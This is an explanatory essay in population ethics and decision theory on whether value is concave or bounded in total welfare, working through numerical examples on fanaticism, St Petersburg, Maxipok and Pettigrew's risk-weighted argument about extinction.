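# Diminishing value of total welfare and risk aversion about human extinction

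## Two views of how welfare adds up to value

Philosophers who compare possible futures often begin by adding up the welfare of everyone in them, but they disagree about how a future's value depends on that total. Some hold that a future with twice as much welfare is twice as good. Others hold that each further unit of welfare adds less value than the one before, so doubling the welfare in an already excellent future makes it only a little better. The dispute belongs partly to population ethics, which ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people, and partly to decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty. It affects how much a society should give up to lower the risk of human extinction, because that depends on how good the future would otherwise be and on whether a small chance of an enormous future can outweigh a safe and moderate one.

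Suppose a decision-maker must choose between guaranteeing humanity a good future and taking a gamble with a 1% chance of a vastly better future and a 99% chance of extinction soon. To work out what each view recommends, let W be total welfare, the sum of everyone's wellbeing in an outcome, with suffering counted as negative. A person who never exists adds nothing to W. We can set W = 0 for extinction soon if we leave out the lives that people have already lived.

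Risk-neutral totalism is the view that an outcome's value is proportional to total welfare, W, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rival view, concave value, holds that V = f(W), where f always rises but rises less steeply as W grows. It ranks options by the expectation of f(W). *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on what people who care about the long-term future should prioritise, discusses the bounded version of this view, in which f also has an upper limit.

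Both views use ordinary expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Any caution comes from the shape of the curve relating total welfare (W) to value, not from the theory itself. For example, a certain W = 1 has the same average welfare as an even chance of W = 0 or W = 2. On a concave curve, however, rising from 1 to 2 adds less value than falling from 1 to 0 removes, so the certain option ranks higher.

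A convenient function of this kind is

f(W) = W/(1 + W) for W of zero or more, and f(W) = W for W below zero.

The function's slope is 1 for every negative total, then falls steadily towards zero as W rises. Value stays below 1 however much welfare there is, but it has no lower limit. This asymmetry is deliberate. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares an imagined solar system packed with beings in excruciating pain to one with ten times as many. The second does seem roughly ten times worse, whereas making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it anywhere near ten times better.

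If the guaranteed future in the opening choice has W = 9 and the vastly better one has W = 999, then on the linear view the guarantee scores 9 and the gamble scores 0.01 × 999 = 9.99, so the gamble is better. On the concave view the guarantee scores 9/10 = 0.9 and the gamble scores 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.01, so the guarantee is much better. A risk-neutral totalist will take the gamble once the chance of success passes about 0.9%. Someone who uses f will want a chance of just over 90%, and would still want more than 90% however much welfare the prize contained.

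### The risk-neutral case for preventing extinction

The best-known argument from the linear view is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom starts by estimating how many people the reachable universe could support. On his rough figures, the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might use each star to power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century. Even if minds can't run on computers, and each star supports ten billion biological humans instead, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

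Bostrom argues from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly. (Existential risk, in his usage, covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.) Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. For standard utilitarians, he concludes, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

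In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate how much good $100 can do in the near term and for the far future. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill's near-term benchmark is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with searching for the remaining large asteroids that might hit the Earth. If the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, their main estimate, $100 spent on the search is worth 300,000 lives. With 10¹⁸ future beings it is worth 0.3 lives, still more than bednets. With 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and never creates digital minds, it is worth 0.00003 lives, far less than bednets. So the case can depend heavily on very large futures,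 including ones that may be quite unlikely. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² beings to the expected number by itself.

The linear view is attractive because a happy life seems to matter just as much whether there are a thousand others or a trillion. Bostrom states as a premise that the way we evaluate outcomes must not discount one person's welfare because many other people are also happy. Concave value does discount it. With the function above, the first unit of welfare adds 0.5 to the value of the world and the tenth adds 1/110, so the same benefit counts 55 times as much in the first case, though the person who enjoys it would notice no difference. Bostrom allows that the premise can be loosened a little, since diversity, for example, might matter and might have diminishing returns. His conclusion still holds as long as some significant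 part of what is good adds up without diminishing returns.

### Utopia, St Petersburg and very long odds

The case for concavity begins with an intuition about a future that already seems good enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia": a hundred billion people alive at any time, wonderfully happy, free to do nearly anything that harms no one, with war replaced by bargaining, nature restored and very little suffering among animals. The paper reports the intuition that no possible future is good enough to justify giving this up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series whose essay on this question he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, cuts the chance to 0.001% and points out that the gamble is still better by a vast margin on the linear view. The utopia occupies one solar system, while about 20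 billion galaxies are potentially within humanity's reach. On the linear view, a 0.001% chance of filling them all well is worth as much as filling 200,000 of them well for certain.

Taken at face value, the intuition supports a ceiling on value, but possibly a high one. Someone can turn down a 0.1% chance of any future, however good, if they think common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the greatest possible value. They are committed to placing it near that maximum only if they would also refuse much better odds. The intuition may also be unreliable, because people are bad at responding to scale. MacAskill cites evidence that the amount people will pay for a charitable programme often hardly varies with its size. He also notes that a person can think a gamble has the better prospects and still think it wrong to impose on everyone else. Some of the revulsion at risking human extinction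 may reflect this moral objection, in which case it is weak evidence about the shape of f.

A second argument comes from the St Petersburg game, a much older puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if the first head comes on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ units of welfare. There is a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible results adds 1 to the expected total, so that total is infinite. A risk-neutral totalist should therefore give up any finite amount of welfare to play, even though every possible result is finite and half the time the prize is only 2. Under f, the game's expected value is about 0.76, the same as that of a guaranteed W of roughly 3.2. The safe future in the opening choice has a value of 0.9, so it is better than playing the game.

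The coin game is artificial, but the same structure arises whenever an option offers a tiny probability of a huge payoff. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to favor such options whenever their expected value is higher, however small the probability. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the thesis that for every good outcome, there is some enormous good such that a tiny chance of it is better, with a matching claim about disasters. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The second option saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it almost certainly saves no one and leaves the thousand to die.

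Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply in part that the real probabilities may not be so extreme. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls a cyclist fanatical for wearing a helmet. By their lower-bound estimate, spending a billion dollars well on the safety of artificial intelligence would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe, which is higher than the chance that the helmet saves the cyclist's life. They admit that the reply is weaker for a single donor, since a gift of $10,000 might change the risk by one part in ten billion.

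A concave f avoids fanaticism only if it is also bounded above. Suppose value were the logarithm of 1 + W, which flattens but has no upper bound. That view would prefer a sure W = 9 to a 1% chance of W = 999, but it would give up the sure W = 9 for a 1% chance of anything above about 10¹⁰⁰. Without an upper bound, a large enough prize outweighs any sure outcome, however small the prize's probability.

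### What it costs to refuse

A ceiling also has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability cut by another 0.1%, and keeps making offers, multiplying the years by ten each time. Every swap looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the holder dies that night.

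There are three possible responses, all uncomfortable. Recklessness means accepting that the last ticket is better than the first. Timidity means holding that at some point a minute drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The third response is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. For anyone who ranks options by expected value, choosing between recklessness and timidity is the same as choosing between unbounded and bounded value.

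The function f is timid, and we can calculate which swap the holder should refuse first. Let each year count as one unit of W. The first three swaps are worth making. Before the fourth, the holder has a ticket for 1,000 years, whose value if it works is 1000/1001, or slightly more than 0.999. Since value can never exceed 1, cutting the probability by a further 0.1% lowers expected value by more than any number of extra years could raise it. The holder should therefore refuse the fourth swap, whether the devil offers ten thousand years, a trillion, or any other number.

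Someone drawn to concave value might accept that and reply that a thousand years is already plenty to lose. Beckstead and Thomas have a second case designed to meet this reply. It starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first step changes this to a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. This gives up one life in an unlikely outcome for 9,000 more in an outcome 99 times as likely, and it is hard to see how it could fail to be an improvement. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life from the smaller. After a thousand steps the smaller number is zero, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people. A timid view may rank this below the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. If it does, and it keeps transitivity, it implies that at least one of the steps is not an improvement. With f, and a life saved as the unit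 of W, the sixth step is not an improvement, because going from a hundred million lives to a billion fails to compensate for losing one life in an outcome 99 times less likely.

This gain seems too small to me only because of where the ceiling sits, but every ceiling produces a similar case somewhere. Timid views also make the ranking of options depend on what happens in remote galaxies. This violates separability, and much of the later argument for risk neutrality relies on that violation. Recklessness conflicts with some very plausible dominance principles, and it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite one. Fanaticism is therefore an objection to linear value, but not a decisive one. And f avoids fanaticism only about good outcomes. Because f has no floor, a one-in-a-million chance of W = −1,000,000 subtracts one unit of value, which is more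 than any good future can add.

### Other things called risk aversion

Being "risk averse" about extinction may mean something other than holding that value is concave. Economists usually mean that extra consumption benefits a person less the more they already have. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use this idea to ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The answer depends on a parameter θ, which measures how fast the usefulness of extra consumption falls. With future utility discounted at 3% a year, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% when θ is 1, about 0.28% when θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% when θ is 2. When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, as f does.

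A risk-neutral totalist can agree with all of this, provided the curve describes how consumption turns into wellbeing. Bostrom himself remarks that money soon stops adding much to an individual's welfare once basic needs are met. In the version of the economic model that counts population, twice as many equally rich people count for twice as much. If value is concave in total welfare, they count for less than twice as much. The curve then applies to everyone's combined welfare, so additional happy people are discounted as well as additional riches.

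In risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, value can stay proportional to total welfare, and caution comes instead from giving an option's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In the opening choice, an agent who squares the probability of the better outcome treats a 1% chance as 0.01%. The gamble on W = 999 then scores about 0.1, less than the sure 9. But a 1% chance of W = 100,000 scores 10, so the agent prefers it to the sure 9. Beckstead and Thomas observe that such weighting leaves an agent reckless unless utility is also bounded. Buchak's theory is a third view, and its implications for extinction need separate treatment.

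Finally, a person may be averse to risk about the difference their own act makes. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of reaching W = 9 and will otherwise go extinct. A donor can either add 0.03 to total welfare whether or not humanity survives, or raise the chance of survival to 52%. If the donor applies f to the state of the world, the second option is better, at 0.468 against 0.465. If the donor applies f to the difference made, the first option is better, at 0.029 against 0.018, because the money spent on survival has a 98% chance of changing nothing. A donor who cares about making a difference therefore leaves humanity at greater risk of extinction to be surer of having helped. Greaves and MacAskill, discussing the related dislike of unknown probabilities, think an altruist should attend to the state of the world. MacAskill also notes that capping the value of the difference one makes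 can lead to choosing an option that gives the world worse prospects by every standard.

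## How concave value changes the priority of preventing extinction

Concave value makes preventing extinction more important in some choices but not in others. Extinction would lose everything, and a cautious decision-maker gives large losses extra weight. But under f, losing a good future can never reduce value by more than 1 unit. Concavity mostly reduces the weight of the other things at stake, by an amount that depends on how good the world already is where they occur.

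### Small sure losses

Suppose humanity's future has W = 99 and faces either a 1% chance of extinction or a certain loss of 0.99 units. A risk-neutral totalist is indifferent, because the expected loss of welfare is 0.99 units in both cases. On the concave view, the future is worth 0.99, so a 1% chance of losing it lowers expected value by 0.0099. The certain loss reduces W from 99 to 98.01, which lowers f by only about 0.0001, so the risk of extinction is about 99 times worse.

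For small risks, this ratio is roughly 1 + W, so it increases with W. A future with W = 0.1 is on a nearly straight part of f, so the risk is only about 1.1 times as bad as the sure loss.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied similar reasoning to physics experiments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven began operating, some people feared that it might create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied partly by arguing from astronomical observations that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Kent multiplied this upper bound by six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Kent argued that a risk as high as the bound would be at least as bad, because the harm to society from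 many deaths is at least proportional to their number.

The figure of 120 comes from expected value alone, so a risk-neutral totalist would accept it. Concavity adds only the words "at least". Kent does not say how much worse the gamble is, and he stresses that the true risk may be zero. Using British radiation limits as a guide, he suggests that a tolerable risk of global catastrophe would have to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if we also count the 10¹⁷ people who might otherwise live in the future. The lower figure assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the number of future lives, which is false on a bounded view.

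The concave view can also require more caution than many people would accept. To remove the 1% risk, someone who uses f should be willing to give up as much as 49.7 of the 99 units for certain. This may be reasonable if it means a world with half as many happy people. But f depends only on total welfare, so they should be willing to make the same sacrifice if the population stays the same and everyone is half as happy. Thinking that a bigger utopia isn't much better gives us no reason to accept making everyone half as happy.

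### Help for people alive now

Suppose that the risk of extinction soon is 20% and that survival would bring W = 999. A donor can either cut the risk by one percentage point or provide one certain unit of welfare to people alive today. On the linear view, cutting the risk gains 9.99 and helping people now gains 1. On the concave view, the gains are about 0.01 and 0.1 respectively, so helping people now is about ten times as valuable.

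This seems to conflict with the collider case, where small ordinary losses counted for very little. The difference is that the unit of welfare may now end up in a world with no other welfare. If humanity survives, the unit raises W from 999 to 1,000 and adds about a millionth to the value of the world. If humanity goes extinct anyway, it raises W from 0 to 1 and adds 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains are 0.0000008 and 0.1, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the outcome in which humanity goes extinct. By contrast, a certain loss of one unit from W = 99 leaves a world that still has 98 units.

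Helping people now therefore looks better the more likely extinction is. With these numbers, it is the better option whenever the risk is above about 2%. The comparison also depends on W excluding past lives. If W included them and they came to 99 units, reducing the risk would be more than four times better than helping people now.

In a 2019 draft of their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion about total welfare tends to make avoiding near-term extinction more important. They compare this with distributing bednets "in a world in which extinction is very far in the future". Their argument depends heavily on that condition, but a donor who hands out bednets doesn't know whether extinction is far off. If a sizeable risk will remain whatever the donor does, the concave view may favour the bednets. The 2021 version has only a short paragraph on the subject,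 without the bednet example, in which they say that risk aversion seems to strengthen the case for strong longtermism because the interventions they discuss reduce catastrophic risks. I think this is too quick, because the claim is more secure for a society that can remove most of the risk than for a donor who can barely change it.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill also consider risk aversion about the difference one makes, which does favour present help. They reply that it would have to be fairly extreme to change the ranking, since the best far-future option is probably at least ten times better than the best near-term one. For very small probabilities, though, mild risk aversion is enough to change it. Suppose a gift has one chance in ten billion of producing 10¹¹ units, so its expected benefit is ten times that of one sure unit. Suppose also that the donor raises benefits to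 the power 0.9, so that a tenfold benefit counts as about eight times as good. The donor then scores the gift at 0.79 and the sure unit at 1.

### Better futures

Preventing extinction also competes for resources with improving the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose survival would normally lead to an ordinary future with W = 9, but could lead to a great one with W = 999. On the linear view, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point adds 0.09 to expected value, while raising the probability that survival leads to the great future by one point adds 9.9, which is 110 times as much. On the concave view, the first change adds 0.009 and the second 0.00099, so increasing survival is about nine times better. If a one-point increase in either probability takes the same resources, increasing survival does more good whenever the ordinary future has more than half the value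 of the great one.

Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests this rule by dividing an action's benefit into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With b for a baseline in which the resources are wasted and x for the action, the benefit is

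(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The rest is its trajectory impact, the gain from a better future if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok is reliable only if the best available actions get nearly all their benefit from existential impact.

The paper's counterexample is a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, we should form this government, although expected value would be 95% of the original with it and 99% without it. A supporter of f might question how often real choices look like this. If the government reduced total welfare by 5%, rather than value, and W would otherwise be 99, forming it would score 0.989 under f and leaving the risk in place would score 0.980.

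A thesis that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy would justify Maxipok, given some modest further assumptions. Dichotomy says that whatever we do, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or close to some very high value. A low ceiling on value would help make this true. With f, welfare totals of 9, 99 and 999 have values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so futures that differ a hundredfold in welfare are close in value. A ceiling also changes what counts as an existential catastrophe. Getting stuck at W = 9 when 999 was possible loses 99% of humanity's potential on the linear view, but only about a tenth on the concave view.

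The paper rejects this defence. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already. A large population elsewhere in the universe would make the curve almost straight over the range that humanity can affect. A ceiling also doesn't reduce the differences in value between futures that are worse than extinction, some of which we might be able to make less bad.

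*No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, examines which moral views make a near-best future easy to reach. It calls these views easygoing and the rest fussy. It measures value by gambles. A future has half the value of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. So someone who thinks that raising the chance of survival matters more than improving the future by the same number of percentage points should be willing to turn down an even gamble between a great future and extinction to keep a guaranteed ordinary future.

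Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) was a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025 about whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures where we survive. A commenter, OscarD, suggested that the answer depends partly on whether value is linear in resources, because if it is, many good futures will capture only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

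MacAskill replied that a ceiling on value is the easiest way to make a near-best future likely, given survival. He found it problematic to give up a guaranteed utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, though the gamble is twice as good on the linear view. The odds are much better than those in his essay, so refusing this gamble is stronger evidence for a low ceiling. But refusing it implies only that the smaller utopia has more than a tenth of the larger one's value, and for survival to take priority, it must have more than half. He didn't endorse concave value either, and called views on which value diminishes "also really problematic".

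Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that concavity matters less than where the ceiling lies. The calculation supports him. If we stretch f so that value reaches half its maximum at W = 1,000,000 instead of W = 1, going from 9 to 999 is again about 110 times better than survival. Mogensen also pointed out that the axioms of expected utility theory require a ceiling when they are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. But this argument, like the St Petersburg game, does not show how high the ceiling is. The case for a low one rests on intuitions about examples like common-sense utopia. MacAskill guessed that, if there is a ceiling, a utopia in our solar system would be more than halfway to it.

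Even with a low ceiling, improving the future may offer a larger total gain than ensuring survival. MacAskill put the chance that this century brings an irreversible end to Earth-originating intelligent life at roughly 1% to 5%. If the chance is 5% and survival means W = 9, removing the whole risk gains 0.045 under f, while raising every surviving future from 9 to 999 gains 0.094. Removing the risk gains less, even though each percentage point of survival is worth more, because there are only five points to gain.

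### Terrible futures

Survival may also lead to something worse than extinction. Suppose it brings either W = 999 or W = −999. A risk-neutral totalist prefers survival if the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. Under f, the good outcome has a value of 0.999 and the bad one −999, so survival is worse than extinction if the probability of the bad outcome is above about 1 in 1,000.

Even a much smaller chance of a terrible future can change priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a terrible future with W = −999. On the linear view, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is about 125 times better than halving the chance of the terrible future, but on the concave view, halving that chance is more than four times better.

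*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a far more extreme version. It assumes that common-sense utopia, which occupies one solar system, is close to the upper bound on value, and that about 10²² star systems are within reach. The worst future we could create would then be over 10²² times as bad as the best is good, so anyone who gives that future a probability above one in 10²² must conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

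This argument works only if value has a low ceiling but no floor, with badness growing in proportion to scale. It also assumes that a star system optimised for suffering would be at least as bad as utopia is good, and that extinction would leave the other stars empty. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that survival could still be better if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos and were more likely than humans to produce a terrible future. The argument is also fanatical about bad outcomes, since a probability of one in 10²² is enough to settle the question.

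The lack of a floor matters most. If f flattened for negative totals as it does for positive ones, W = −999 would be worth −0.999, and survival would be bad only if the chance of the terrible future were above one half. With a floor at −10, and W = −999 valued close to it, the threshold would be around 1 in 11. But floors are hard to defend, because in a world already close to the floor, a 50% chance of cancelling out all the suffering would justify a 50% chance of multiplying it a trillionfold. I find this harder to accept than the pro-extinction result, at least when the chance of a terrible future is not minuscule.

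Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* reaches a pro-extinction conclusion by a different route, using risk-weighted expected utility. But even if survival is bad in expectation, longtermists may have better options than hastening extinction. Greaves and MacAskill point out that work on the safety of artificial intelligence could still be valuable, because it aims to improve a long-lasting civilisation that, in the scenarios they consider, will exist either way.

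How readily a concave view favours extinction also depends on when the curve is applied. W already subtracts suffering from happiness, so f applies to the balance, which Forethought calls joint aggregation. Separate aggregation instead applies the curve to goods and bads individually, then adds the results. For example, a mixed future might contain 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, and a pure future 5 units of good and no bad. Joint aggregation gives f(9) = 0.9 for the mixed future and f(5) = 0.83 for the pure one, so the mixed future is better. Separate aggregation gives the mixed future f(10) + f(−1), or about −0.09, which is worse than extinction. Since goods can never add as much as 1, no amount of happiness could make up for that unit of suffering.

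Under joint aggregation, a future with a million units of suffering and a million units of happiness is exactly as good as extinction, but adding nine more units of happiness raises its value to 0.9. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it strange that such a small change could make so much difference, and they think separate aggregation is more natural. But separate aggregation makes a near-best future extremely hard to reach. Suppose value has a floor as far below zero as its ceiling is above it, and common-sense utopia is just over halfway to the ceiling. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then lose more than half of its achievable value if it used one star's worth of resources for bad ends.

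They conclude that the easygoing bounded views are those that aggregate jointly and put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes to the universe. Unless these views also have a meaningful floor, they are the ones on which a small chance of a terrible future can make survival worse than extinction.

### Uncertainty about the curve

Someone unsure whether value is linear or bounded might try to average the views. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty with two options. A safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, and every view sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, their illustrative values give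 these scores:

| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The upside-focused option does very badly in a simple average because the −999.3 outweighs all the other scores. But that average assumes that the three views agree about how much better the best future is than extinction, and they need not. We could instead suppose that the linear view and the view with no floor agree about how bad suffering is, and that the two bounded views agree about how good the best future is. Both bounded views' scores then shrink by a factor of 10,000 relative to the linear view's, and the upside-focused option averages 0.17 against 0.02.

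MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid strong conclusions about such comparisons, but they think it implausible to fix the value of the best feasible future at 1 for every view. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using that method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight.

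## Pettigrew's argument that risk aversion favours extinction

A concave view with no floor can make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a similar conclusion using Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which keeps value linear but changes the decision rule. He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He says he doesn't know what to conclude from it, and hopes readers will think harder about how attitudes to risk should affect moral decisions, rather than redirect their donations or give up on effective altruism.

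### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who cares only about pleasure and enjoys her two hundredth new species as much as her first. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems quite rational to choose the first.

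Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows this. List an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the agent will get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a risk function r of the probability of doing at least that well. This function rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, like x², the agent is risk-avoidant. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses the example of a trip to the beach worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 4, but with r(x) = x² the formula gives 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3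 = 3.12.

The risky reserve scores 100 × r(1/2) for Sheila, so she prefers the safe one if r(1/2) is below 0.49. If r(x) = xᵏ, this holds for any k above about 1.03.

A sceptic might explain Sheila's preference for 49 birds for certain by denying that she values 100 birds more than twice as much, but the Allais paradox is harder to explain this way. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes two choices, each between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. In the first, both options also pay $1 million in the other 89% of cases, so the safer option is a guaranteed $1 million. In the second, both pay nothing in those cases. People tend to take the guaranteed $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

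Expected utility theory can't allow this pattern, whatever the shape of the utility function for money, unless feelings such as regret count as part of the outcome. Its independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third gamble never changes which is better, so the other 89% of cases should make no difference. Buchak's theory drops this axiom. With r(x) = x², and $5 million worth twice as much as $1 million, the guaranteed million scores 1 against 0.990 for the gamble, while in the other choice the chance of $5 million scores 0.020 against 0.012 for the chance of $1 million. Concave value is compatible with the axiom because it changes only the values of outcomes.

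The two views also differ on welfare that exists whatever anyone does. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises every option's risk-weighted score by that amount, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose that past lives add a million units to both options in the opening choice between a sure W = 9 and a 1% chance of W = 999. An agent with r(x) = x² still prefers the sure 9. Someone who applies f to the total now prefers the gamble, because f is almost straight over such a short range. One certain unit of help for people alive today always adds exactly 1 to the risk-weighted score, whereas under f it becomes more valuable when extinction is likely.

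### Four possible futures

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live such lives for a billion years. In the long miserable future, the same number suffer for just as long. The middling future covers everything from a shorter happy period to a billion mediocre years. In the fourth future, humanity goes extinct within a century.

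The table gives each future's value and probability if the donor does nothing, followed by its contribution to the total under each decision rule.

| Future | Value | Probability | Expected value | Risk-weighted, r(x) = x¹·⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Extinction | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 | 150 |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |

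In expected value terms, the long happy future outweighs the long miserable one by a hundred to one. With r(x) = x¹·⁵, the miserable future outweighs everything else combined, and the total is about −1.1 × 10¹². Certain extinction would therefore be better than the status quo.

A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and the other three probabilities adjust in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life. But the same donation lowers the risk-weighted total by about 9 million, because the combined contribution of the happy and middling futures rises by about 6 million while that of the miserable future falls by about 15 million. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effect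 on the risk-weighted total, so it ranks first.

This doesn't require extreme caution in everyday choices. Someone with this risk function values an even chance of seeing 100 birds the same as seeing about 35 for certain, and an 80% chance the same as seeing about 72. In Pettigrew's model, the ranking reverses once the exponent exceeds about 1.41.

Most of the change comes from discounting the happy future, not from giving extra weight to misery. The function x¹·⁵ increases the weight of a very unlikely worst outcome by only half, but it divides the weight of a 10⁻⁵ chance of the best outcome by about 316. Other risk-avoidant functions don't do this. For example, r(x) = 0.4x + 0.6x² also makes the even chance of 100 birds worth 35, but the happy future then contributes 4 × 10¹³ and the miserable one −1.6 × 10¹², so the donor should give to the Happy Future Fund. Moderate risk aversion therefore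 isn't enough to establish the conclusion, which also depends on how r treats chances of one in 100,000. We can learn little about that from intuitions about birdwatching.

### Changing the numbers

Pettigrew tests whether the result holds under other assumptions. He finds that, with an exponent of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead whatever the initial probability of extinction, and for donations that change that probability by between one in ten million and one in a hundred. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't change the ranking if it multiplies every future's value by the same factor.

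The result is weaker if the happy future contains goods, such as great art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. With an exponent of 1.5, Pettigrew finds that preventing extinction is better if these goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, even multiplying its value by eight isn't enough.

Pettigrew also supposes that both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future humanity has. In effect, this doubles the chance of the long happy future and divides the chance of the long miserable one by a number n. With an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction is better once n is slightly above 1. With an exponent of 1.7, n has to be nearly 5, and with an exponent of 2, even n = 9 is too low. Pettigrew accepts that this ranking is very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion.

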